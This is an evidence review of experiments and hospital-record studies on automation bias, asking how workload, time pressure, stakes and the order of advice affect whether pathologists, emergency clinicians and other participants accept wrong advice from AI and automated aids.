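Another possible explanation is that the participants were students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, specialists did tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice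 properly. The prescribing study falls between these groups, because its cases resembled a junior doctor's work, but only seven students had any training in electronic prescribing and their mistakes harmed nobody.

Experienced doctors might over-rely less than these students did, but that does not mean complexity would affect them more. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise tend to rely more heavily on AI as a task becomes more complex, which would make students more likely than experts to show an effect. Most of the students could also have checked less than they did, since the group opened the reference in 65% of cases and only 11 of the 120 never opened it.

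The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The extra work was in making the correction, which is different from the mental effort of finding the error, but a busy fraud analyst who has to fill in a long form to overrule a score faces both.

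### Measuring load from the brain

Researchers can avoid the problem with self-reports by measuring load before people see any advice. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in 240 blurred or distorted images. For each image, participants had six seconds to choose one of four answers, then saw the AI's answer and chose again. The AI was right 80% of the time.

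The researchers compared two brain rhythms during the first choice, one that tends to strengthen as a task becomes more demanding and one that tends to weaken. A clustering program used the readings to sort each person's decisions into low and high workload. For images the researchers had already classed as easy or hard, the sorting matched their classification 79% of the time.

People's odds of resisting wrong advice at high workload were about a tenth of their odds at low workload. For example, someone who resisted wrong advice 80% of the time at low workload would resist it only about 29% of the time at high workload. People were no more likely to accept correct advice at high workload, so they had not simply decided to trust the AI whenever the task got hard. On high-workload images, people with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone.

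This seems to contradict the prescribing experiment, but the workload here came from the difficulty of the image. A person who cannot tell whether a grey blur is a boat or a bird has little reason to prefer their own guess, even with nothing else to do. Participants also could not look up the answer, as the prescribing students could. The experiment shows that people over-rely on automation more when they find a decision hard. It does not show that an unrelated burden, such as seven other patients, would make them over-rely on it for an easy decision.

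The way Zhang and colleagues counted errors also exaggerates the difference. Suppose ten people choose a wrong answer, the AI then recommends a different wrong answer, and five of them switch to it. The formula counts those five as over-reliant and leaves out the five who kept their answer. People give more wrong first answers on hard images, so measured over-reliance would rise even if they were no more willing to defer to the AI. It is unclear how much of the tenfold difference comes from this.

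The six-second limit was the same for every image, so it cannot explain the gap between low and high workload. Other researchers have varied the time available instead. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes their results as mixed.

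## Experiments that shorten the time or lengthen the queue

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites mixed results on time pressure, including two experiments that disagree. In a 2008 experiment by Rice and others, people depended on automation more when time was short, but in Rieger and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), people relied on it less. Results differ partly because experiments count reliance differently, and probably also because some people see the advice before they have made up their minds and others only afterwards.

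### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Laboratories test tumours for mutations that help doctors choose a treatment. A test works only if enough of the cells in the sample are cancerous (25% for direct DNA sequencing), so a pathologist first looks at a stained slice of tissue and estimates their share. Pathologists usually make this estimate at a glance, and they often disagree.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with estimates from an AI system, which were very accurate for about half of the images and often far off for the rest. In each round, they had ten seconds each for half of the images and no time limit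 for the others.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias if the expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates that experts made with the AI, or about 7%. The countdown made no difference, with 19 cases in the 280 timed estimates and 19 in the 280 untimed ones.

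This 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The share of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned must be higher. If, for example, experts working alone had judged 100 estimates correctly where the AI was on the wrong side of the line, the 38 cases would be 38% of those correct judgements. With correct advice from the AI, experts also corrected 29 estimates they had got wrong alone.

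A second measure shows how far the experts moved towards the AI:

dependence = |second − first| ÷ (|second − first| + |second − AI|)

Here "first" is the expert's unaided estimate, "second" is the estimate made with the AI, and "AI" is the system's own figure. An expert who first answers 60%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 50% has moved halfway to the AI's figure and scores 0.5. An expert who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that average dependence rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The 2024 paper gives 0.49 and 0.55 for the same experiment.

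Dependence can rise while the number of overturned judgements stays the same. If the expert in the example settles on 48% when hurried, the dependence score rises to 0.6, but the estimate is still well above 25%, so the classification does not change. Dependence is also an average over good and bad advice, while the count includes only cases where bad advice moved someone's estimate across the threshold. The 19 cases on each side are also too few to rule out a real change. By a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent, the rate could have risen or fallen by about four percentage points, more than half of the original rate.

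Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though no more frequent. In the cases of automation bias they counted, the average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. This is weak evidence, because the errors varied so much from case to case that the gap could well be due to chance, and the researchers report it only as a description.

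The rise in dependence is better supported because it is based on nearly all of the estimates, but the method may account for part of it. The formula ignores direction, so an expert whose second estimate moves away from the AI's still scores above zero. Hurried estimates were less accurate even without the AI, and more variable estimates will differ more between rounds regardless of the advice. The AI's figure also had more weight under time pressure in a regression that accounts for direction (0.48, compared with 0.41), although less reliable first estimates could also contribute to that result.

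Relying on the AI did not hurt the hurried experts' accuracy on average. Working alone, experts were off by 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2, so hurried experts with the AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it. Time pressure does not seem to have made the experts less confident. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that their average confidence with the AI was 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it.

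### Customers waiting in line

In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider studied the pressure of a queue rather than a countdown on each case. Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and picked one of eight others, and they could click a button to see an algorithm's choice. Their pay depended on how much the customer liked the joke and how soon the customer received it, including time spent in the queue. In the busy condition, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, and participants could see the queue grow at the side of the screen.

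Snyder and colleagues found that people were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when arrivals were faster and when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better algorithm made better recommendations and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations. Only the better algorithm saved time, and only when the queue was busy. In the other conditions, people spent the time they might have saved deciding whether to take the advice, even though working faster would have earned them more in every condition. People in the earlier experiments on congestion and diagnostic tests made a similar mistake by running too many tests when the system was busy.

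Most of this reliance looks sensible, since delay cost participants money and the better algorithm improved their recommendations. The experiment is a poor test of over-reliance because a joke recommendation has no clear right answer for a careful person to find. It shows that a queue can increase reliance even when no case has its own deadline.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 people recruited online predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They saw an AI prediction alongside the facts, before making their own, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. For these they chose cases of medium difficulty, in which people should have known enough to notice the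 mistake.

Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25, so the wrong-advice error rate fell from 52% to 33%. The researchers' confidence interval is wide, implying an improvement of 1.5 to 27 percentage points with the extra 15 seconds. This first experiment also had no control condition without the aid, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the advice.

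*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied how long participants had to study a problem and how long they had to make a final decision. Participants studied the problem, gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. They tended to keep their first answers, but those with longer for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of study time depended on the task.

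More time therefore reduced reliance in one experiment and increased it in the other. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that anchoring could explain both results in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a study of AI support for trauma teams. Participants started from the AI's prediction in the first experiment and from their own answer in the second, and both groups needed time to move away from their starting point.

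Effort could explain the results almost as well as anchoring does. Comparing a suggestion with an answer one has already given takes effort, and someone with only a few seconds may leave the answer as it is. Anchoring also doesn't explain everything Cao and colleagues found. People who have had little time to study a problem should hold their first answer less firmly and give it up more easily, but they did not consistently do so.

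In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) tested both orders with the same puzzles. Participants prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI usually recommended the best medicine, but about 20% of the time it recommended a correct but second-best one, and about 20% of the time a wrong one. Giving the same answer as the AI counted as over-reliance when that answer was second-best or wrong. Participants under time pressure had a 60-second timer for each puzzle, which turned red at zero, but they could still answer after that.

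In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, and one saw it after giving a first answer. A mixed group got one of these three conditions at random for each puzzle.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
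|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| Advice second | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |
| Mixed | 50% | 44% | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 |

The score gives half marks for a second-best medicine. When the advice came first, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008), as anchoring predicts. When the advice came second, people in a hurry should have anchored on their own answer and relied on the AI less, but over-reliance rose by 8 points, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal. They note that their timer shortened both stages of the decision. People may abandon their first answer more easily if they rushed it, but rushing the second look makes them less likely to change it, so the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

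The timer did not increase the mixed group's over-reliance on advice in advice-first puzzles. Even without a timer, people in this group over-relied on that advice more than people who always saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely more on help they get only some of the time.

Under a timer, scores fell by 15 points for people without the AI but by only 3 for people who saw its advice first. The AI's advantage over working alone therefore grew from 11 points to 23, despite the 18-point rise in people's acceptance of its bad advice. Some of that bad advice was only second-best, so people who followed it lost half a mark.

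The pathology experiment fits this pattern. The experts first judged each image alone, but two weeks passed before they saw it again with the AI's estimate on the screen, and few are likely to have remembered their own figures. They made their second estimate in much the same position as someone who sees the advice first, and they depended on the advice more when they were hurried.

Making people judge first can worsen their work when time is short. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who could use a language model from the start of an essay task with people who had to work alone, either at first or throughout. Those who had the model from the start wrote better essays when they had too little time, but tended to write worse ones when they had enough. Extra time greatly helped people who began alone but did little for the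 others. The essay scores do not measure who accepted wrong statements from the model, but they suggest that requiring people to think before consulting the machine works best when they have enough time to think.

### More time without better decisions

Extra seconds help only if people use them to question the advice. In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave some people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Others had about 18 seconds every time. This experiment did have a control without AI advice. Participants could also see three facts that the AI lacked, so they had a real chance of correcting it.

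When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people with the extra time gave the right answer in 37.5% of cases, hardly better than the 36.4% among people with constant time. People without the AI, who also had 25 seconds, were right in 61.8%, so the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points even when both groups had the same time. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when participants also saw a label showing that the AI's confidence was low. Everyone who saw the labels also had the adjusted times, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, but the change in time alone made very little difference.

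The short deadlines did not make people agree with the AI more often either. When they had 10 seconds and a high-confidence prediction, people in the group without labels agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with about 88% for people who had more time on average. The researchers suspect that this group had come to distrust the AI because the only predictions they had time to examine were its weakest. Over all 40 cases, every group scored between 61% and 62%, including the people who worked without the AI.

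Johnson (2026) set no deadline in *Raising the Stakes*. Fifty-two people looked for an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The high-stakes group believed that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The others read about a mild disease and stood to lose £1.50. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis with the AI but had a higher wrong-advice error rate.

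In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a case were more likely to stick to a correct first judgement when the AI contradicted it. In the high-stakes group, this link almost disappeared. This fits poorly with the effort account, which predicts more careful checking when the stakes are higher. But these participants had nothing to look up and could only study the picture for longer. Johnson suggests that the difficulty of the task left them unsure of their own judgement and more willing to defer under pressure. The manipulation may also have been weaker than intended, because both groups gave the task the same median rating for importance, the highest available.

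Other experiments show why it matters to separate the effects of time pressure from reliance on automation. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure, mainly because people under high pressure missed more targets. The automated aid lowered accuracy by less, from an average of 88.3% without it to 86.3% with it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* does report more reliance under time pressure when people judge whether two images show the same face.

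### From a countdown to a shift

In a laboratory, researchers can change the time limit and nothing else. The second alien experiment randomly assigned participants to timed and untimed groups, which had the same puzzles and the same AI. The timers therefore caused the rise in over-reliance when advice came first. In a hospital or a bank, busy hours also bring different cases and often different staff.

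Whether a laboratory deadline resembles one at work depends on how long the task normally takes. The face-matching paper cites studies in which people with no time limit usually answered within five or six seconds. Accuracy was lower with a two-second limit than with a limit of eight or ten seconds. Reported targets at passport control are 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Officers have other things to do in that time, but a two-second laboratory limit may still be much harsher than the pressure at the desk.

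Time limits on single cases also take away a choice people have at work. A fraud analyst can clear three obvious alerts in a minute and spend the time saved on a doubtful one. Participants in the student-prediction experiment could not move on until the clock ran out, even if they had finished. *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges a similar problem, since pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens they must get through, not from a countdown on each. Snyder and colleagues' queue is more realistic in this respect. If people at work save their time for the cases that need it, experiments with a fixed countdown will exaggerate the harm of hurrying.

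These experiments may also understate the effect, because a countdown adds little to what a person has to remember, and none of them combined a deadline with keeping track of several patients. As in the prescribing experiment, wrong advice was also common, which may have kept people more alert than they would be at work.

People can also keep hurrying after the time pressure ends. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice-first puzzles was 56% with the timers and 51% without, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). The researchers noticed that people who began without a timer worked more slowly in that first block than in any later one, because they kept up the faster pace of the timed blocks even when the timer was gone. Participants in the busy joke queue likewise defaulted to the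 better algorithm increasingly often in later rounds, and they worked for only 25 minutes in all.

If the same happens on a real shift, a doctor who stops checking the machine's readings during an early evening rush may not start again when the waiting room empties. A study comparing busy and quiet hours of the same shift could then find little difference between them, even though the rush had changed how the doctor worked in both.

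## Emergency clinicians given wrong advice in simulated cases

Apart from the pathologists, few of the people in the timed experiments did similar work for a living. Emergency clinicians train to decide quickly with incomplete information, so they might resist bad advice better than volunteers without that training. Researchers have tested clinicians on invented or reconstructed cases, sometimes with errors planted in the advice. The results show how often clinicians accept wrong advice and at what point in a decision it affects them. But none of these experiments compared heavy and light loads, so they cannot show whether load makes the problem worse.

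### A false heart attack on the printout

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) in internal or emergency medicine a short description of a patient with chest pain and a single ECG. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts had no machine reading, and the others had a false one. The false reading, reproduced in *Article review* (2010), a blog post about the experiment, suggested an acute infarct (a heart attack) and repeated this as "ACUTE MI" between rows of asterisks. The patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can look like a heart attack on an ECG.

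The residents first classified the tracing as normal, non-diagnostic, or diagnostic of ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) or infarct. They then chose between minimal drug treatment, maximal drug treatment and urgent revascularisation (restoring blood flow through a blocked artery). The correct answers were "non-diagnostic" and minimal drug treatment.

The false reading did not detectably change how residents classified the tracing (p = 0.62), but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, compared with 10% of those who did not see it (p = 0.01). Southern and Arnsten warn that studies measuring only doctors' interpretations will underestimate the effect of machine errors on treatment.

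Even residents who classified the tracing the same way chose different treatments. Among the 48 who thought it showed ischaemia or infarct, 54% of those with the false reading recommended revascularisation, compared with 25% of those without it (p = 0.048). The category may have been too broad to show differences in how they read the tracing, because it covers both patients who need drugs and observation and patients who need a procedure within the hour. The machine's label pointed to the second group. The label may also have made residents more certain of a conclusion they would have reached anyway.

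The false reading therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points of the revascularisation recommendations. The full wrong-advice error rate was probably above 30%, because maximal drug treatment was also a wrong answer. But the experiment used only one ECG, and nearly half of the residents misread it, with or without the machine's reading. A false "ACUTE MI" on a clearly normal tracing might have misled fewer of them. The residents were also at teaching conferences, with no patients waiting. In a hospital, a cardiologist would usually look at the tracing before the procedure began.

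Other experiments did find an effect on ECG interpretation itself. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti had 30 internal medicine residents interpret ten ECGs for *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003). The residents agreed with the machine's mistakes 68% of the time when its interpretation appeared on the tracing, and 35% of the time when it did not. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single wrong suggestion also substantially reduced accuracy. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, so a busy doctor who double-checks only the tracings they feel unsure about may miss many of the errors.

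### Trauma decisions against a clock

The trauma study by Mastrianni and colleagues came closer to the pressure of an emergency. Thirty-five clinicians from six American hospital systems worked through 12 online cases, which the researchers had reconstructed from the records of injured children. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. In each case, a voice took about a minute and a half to read out the ambulance report and then the examination findings, while a clock counted down. Participants could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the voice stopped. The researchers analysed two decisions per case: whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. They excluded one participant who had technical problems, which left 816 decisions.

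Participants had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a display gathered the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment after the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. They gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, and told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

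Participants' odds of making a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the display and recommendations as without AI support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Accuracy was about 56% without AI support and between 64% and 68% with both. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the recommendations, because results with the display alone fell in between and did not differ clearly from either.

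With three wrong recommendations per person, there were 102 decisions. In 31 of these, the participant answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Of the other 71, 36 ended with the right answer, 34 ended with the wrong one, and one ran out of time. But in 26 of the 34 wrong decisions, the participant had chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation. In only two did the participant switch from right to wrong, and in the other six the participant first answered after seeing the recommendation.

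These figures give very different error rates, depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers, among participants who saw the wrong recommendation | 34 of 71 | 48% |
| Wrong answers chosen after it appeared | 8 of 71 | 11% |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones | 2 of 31 | 6% |
| Wrong answers from participants who had not answered before it appeared | 6 of 12 | 50% |

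Participants got 48% of decisions wrong when the AI's advice was wrong, while participants without AI got about 44% of their decisions wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues had put the wrong recommendations on borderline decisions, which participants found much harder than the others, so people would probably have made more errors on these than on other decisions even without advice. The wrong advice may therefore have caused almost no additional errors. Across all decisions in the cases with recommendations, the researchers found no effect of whether the recommendation was correct (p = 0.47).

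The 6% rate is low partly because these participants had already committed to an answer. The 50% rate comes from participants who had not yet committed, but it rests on only 12 decisions, and guessing would have given the same result. These participants may also have waited because they found the decision difficult.

Wrong advice can also do harm by confirming a mistake. When a correct recommendation contradicted a wrong answer, participants changed the answer in 15 of 66 cases. At that rate, correct recommendations would have led participants to correct about six of the 26 answers that were already wrong before they received wrong advice. They would not have had that chance without AI either.

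In the debriefing, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One surgical resident thought they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. Junior doctors may therefore defer to AI more at work than they did in this experiment.

Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure increased reliance. The limit may not have been very tight, since participants ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions. They chose to give about half of their first answers early, after the ambulance report and vital signs but before the examination findings.

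In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, participants had moved on before it appeared. They avoided 31 wrong recommendations but also missed 103 correct ones. If clinicians decide even earlier under a heavy load, late advice could have less influence on them. An ECG machine's reading would not lose influence this way, because it arrives with the tracing.

### Alerts that doctors could check

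Emergency doctors in Turkey changed their minds more readily in a simulation by Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*. All 231 participants worked in emergency departments, though about half were general practitioners. Each looked at 20 chest X-rays online, half of which showed a pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. For each image, they first said whether they suspected a pneumothorax. They then saw the image again with an AI system's output, which drew a box around any pneumothorax it detected, and said whether they would order a computed tomography (CT) scan.

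In the five subtle cases, doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the alert, they wanted a CT scan for 211 of those answers (62%). Clinicians in the trauma study corrected a wrong answer only 23% of the time when a correct recommendation contradicted it. The box on the X-ray may explain some of the difference, because it showed doctors where to look. Ordering a scan is also a smaller commitment than deciding on brain surgery.

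Cırıl and colleagues included only images that the AI had read correctly, so they did not test how doctors respond to its errors. A false alert would probably also have led to more CT scans, but those scans would usually have shown the error and prevented an unnecessary chest drain. If the AI had missed a pneumothorax, nothing on the screen would have prompted a scan, and a doctor who had also missed it might have sent the patient home.

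Doctors also gave logically inconsistent answers to the survey's two questions about 30% of the time. In some cases, a doctor said that a pneumothorax was present and then that the AI had removed the need for a scan the doctor had never requested. The 62% is therefore only a rough guide to what the same doctors would do with a real patient.

### Plausible errors from a language model

A language model's diagnosis is harder to check than a box drawn on an X-ray, and its fluent, confident wording might make people trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

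Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would still follow a language model's mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

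Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score also gave credit for supporting evidence and proposed next steps. On whether their first-choice diagnosis was right, physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 76.1%, compared with 90.5% for the others.

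These averages understate the effect on the flawed cases because the recommendations for the other three were sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, physicians with the flawed recommendations would have chosen the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the flawed ones, a wrong-advice error rate of about 38%. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the error rate was probably higher among those who read the bad advice.

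The trial had no group without AI, so the comparison combines the effect of receiving bad advice with the effect of missing out on good advice. If physicians working alone would have chosen the right diagnosis 75% of the time, then 13 points of the 29-point gap on the flawed cases would come from being misled and 16 from not having the correct answer.

The trial shows that many physicians were susceptible to AI errors after taking a course in evaluating AI output. The effect of the course is unknown because every participant had taken it. The trial did not test emergency clinicians as a group or the effect of cognitive load. Eligibility depended on medical registration and the AI course, and participants had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which is long for a crowded emergency department. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning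 Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a behavioural prompt as a remedy.

### How better advice changes the chance of catching an error

Language models may also give better advice than many doctors could produce alone. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two physicians on 76 real cases from an emergency department in Boston. At each of three stages, the model and the physicians read the same text from the patient's record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

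| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was greatest at triage, when the least information was available, and was statistically significant at the first two stages. However, neither physician was an emergency doctor. According to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), both were board-certified in internal medicine, and the researchers selected only patients who had been admitted to the hospital, which excluded those the emergency department treated and sent home.

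Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident, argues in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that emergency doctors would have had far more practice interpreting such limited information. The two physicians came closest to the model at admission, the stage they knew best. But the graders applied the same standard at every stage, and the additional information at admission may have limited how far the model could outperform them.

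The emergency comparison doesn't directly measure over-reliance, because nobody in it saw the model's advice before deciding. Wei Xing, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, suggests that physicians in another part of the same paper may have unconsciously deferred to the older GPT-4 model. On questions about how to manage patients, physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, almost the same as the 42% that GPT-4 scored alone, while physicians without it scored 34%. But on a set of diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, physicians using it scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%. If the physicians using GPT-4 had habitually deferred to it, they would have scored much closer to 92%, so they seem to have made too little use of good advice.

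As advice improves, it becomes harder for a doctor to know when to overrule it. Suppose a model is right in 67% of cases and a doctor in 55%, roughly the scores of o1 and the better physician at triage, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the model will be right in about 30, and only the doctor in about 18. So when only one of them is right, it will be the doctor about three times in eight. If a better model is right in 90% of cases, that falls to about one in eight.

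A doctor who overrules the better model on instinct will therefore usually be wrong. Catching its errors takes new evidence, such as another test or a second look at the patient, and busy doctors have little time to gather it. The numbers are probably optimistic, because cases the model gets wrong are likely to be hard for the doctor too. In the earlier inequality, better advice lowers q, the chance that the advice is wrong, and may also lower d, the chance that a check finds the error. Both changes make checking less worthwhile, so even a sensible doctor will check less often and catch a smaller share of the errors.

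People may also trust advice more after it has been right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the fall, but an emergency doctor may see hundreds of correct readings before a wrong one.

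Patients can still be better off. If the first model makes 33 errors in 100 cases and doctors catch half of them, about 16 remain. If the better model makes 10 errors and doctors catch none, 10 remain. The doctors' error rate when given wrong advice has doubled from 50% to 100%, but total errors have fallen.

The count weights all errors equally, but Panthagani points out that an emergency doctor's first task is to find conditions that could kill the patient, even if a harmless explanation is more likely. A model that named the final diagnosis more often but missed more of the deadly conditions would be worse at triage, especially if doctors had stopped checking it. In a separate set of 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of must-not-miss diagnoses that appeared on each list at triage. An early version of o1 included a median of 92%, not significantly more than the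 physicians did.

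## What hospital records show about load and machine readings

None of those simulations varied how busy the clinicians were. In a real emergency department, the load changes from hour to hour, and the hospital's computers log most of what physicians do. Researchers have used these logs to compare busy and quiet moments and to count how often physicians overrule a machine. They have rarely done both in the same study, so there is little evidence on how load affects physicians' responses to machine advice.

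### Busy physicians order more tests

In *Thinking versus Doing* (2026), Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues studied 76,001 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between mid-2017 and mid-2019. They asked how the same physician treats similar patients when other patients demand more or less attention.

The researchers estimated load from what staff knew before a physician took over, such as the patient's age, main complaint, vital signs and urgency score from the triage nurse. A statistical model used this information to predict how many orders the patient would need, how long the physician would spend on notes, and how many specialists would have to give an opinion. The researchers then combined the three predictions into one complexity score. They could not measure load by the work each patient actually received, because a busy physician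 might order more tests for everyone, which would make the patients look more complex than they were.

A physician's load at any moment was the sum of the scores of the other patients they had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. For example, four other patients with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 4 gave a load of 9. The number of patients explained about 86% of the variation in load, and their complexity explained the rest.

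The comparison would mislead if physicians tended to get sicker patients when they were busy. In San Francisco, physicians took their next patient from a shared board, knowing only the complaint and the urgency score. They usually took whoever had waited longest among the most urgent, so whether a patient got a busy physician depended largely on when patients happened to arrive. Handel and colleagues also compared each physician with themselves at different loads, and adjusted for complaint, urgency, time of day, day of the week and time into the shift. Patients still differed slightly with the physician's load, but too little to matter much.

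| Outcome | Change with one standard deviation more load | Highest load compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests per batch of orders | 4% more | 9% more (top and bottom fifths) |
| The 25 most common tests | 7% more | 19% more (fifths) |
| Rarer tests | 5% fewer | 16% fewer (fifths) |
| Time spent editing notes | 7% less | 23% less (fifths) |
| Medication orders | No detectable change | No detectable change (fifths) |
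| Admission to hospital | 9% likelier | 28% likelier (top and bottom tenths) |

A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. In the fifth hour of a shift, for example, the average load was 8.6 and the standard deviation was 4.8. The percentages for tests represent small numbers of tests, because a batch contained only 1.3 diagnostic tests on average. Most of the increase in testing came from the busiest fifth of moments, which suggests that physicians cope with moderate loads without changing much.

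The figure for admissions is also relative. If a physician admitted 20 of 100 similar patients at the lightest loads, they would admit about 26 at the heaviest. The extra patients seem to have been healthier than those physicians usually admitted, with fewer abnormal vital signs on arrival. Handel and colleagues suggest that busy physicians were less sure of the diagnosis and admitted people as a precaution. The study was too small to show whether load affected deaths.

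The result for admissions needs more caution than the result for tests. The researchers used the load at the moment of ordering for tests, but the physician's highest load during the visit for admissions. A longer visit gives load more chances to peak, and patients who need admission may well stay longer. Some of the 28% could therefore reflect long visits rather than an effect of load.

These results show that physicians ordered more tests. They also suggest that physicians thought less, which is inferred from the shift towards routine tests and the shorter time spent on notes. The results do not show more reliance on automated advice, because the researchers did not measure whether physicians followed alerts or machine readings. They name reliance on decision aids as a subject for later work.

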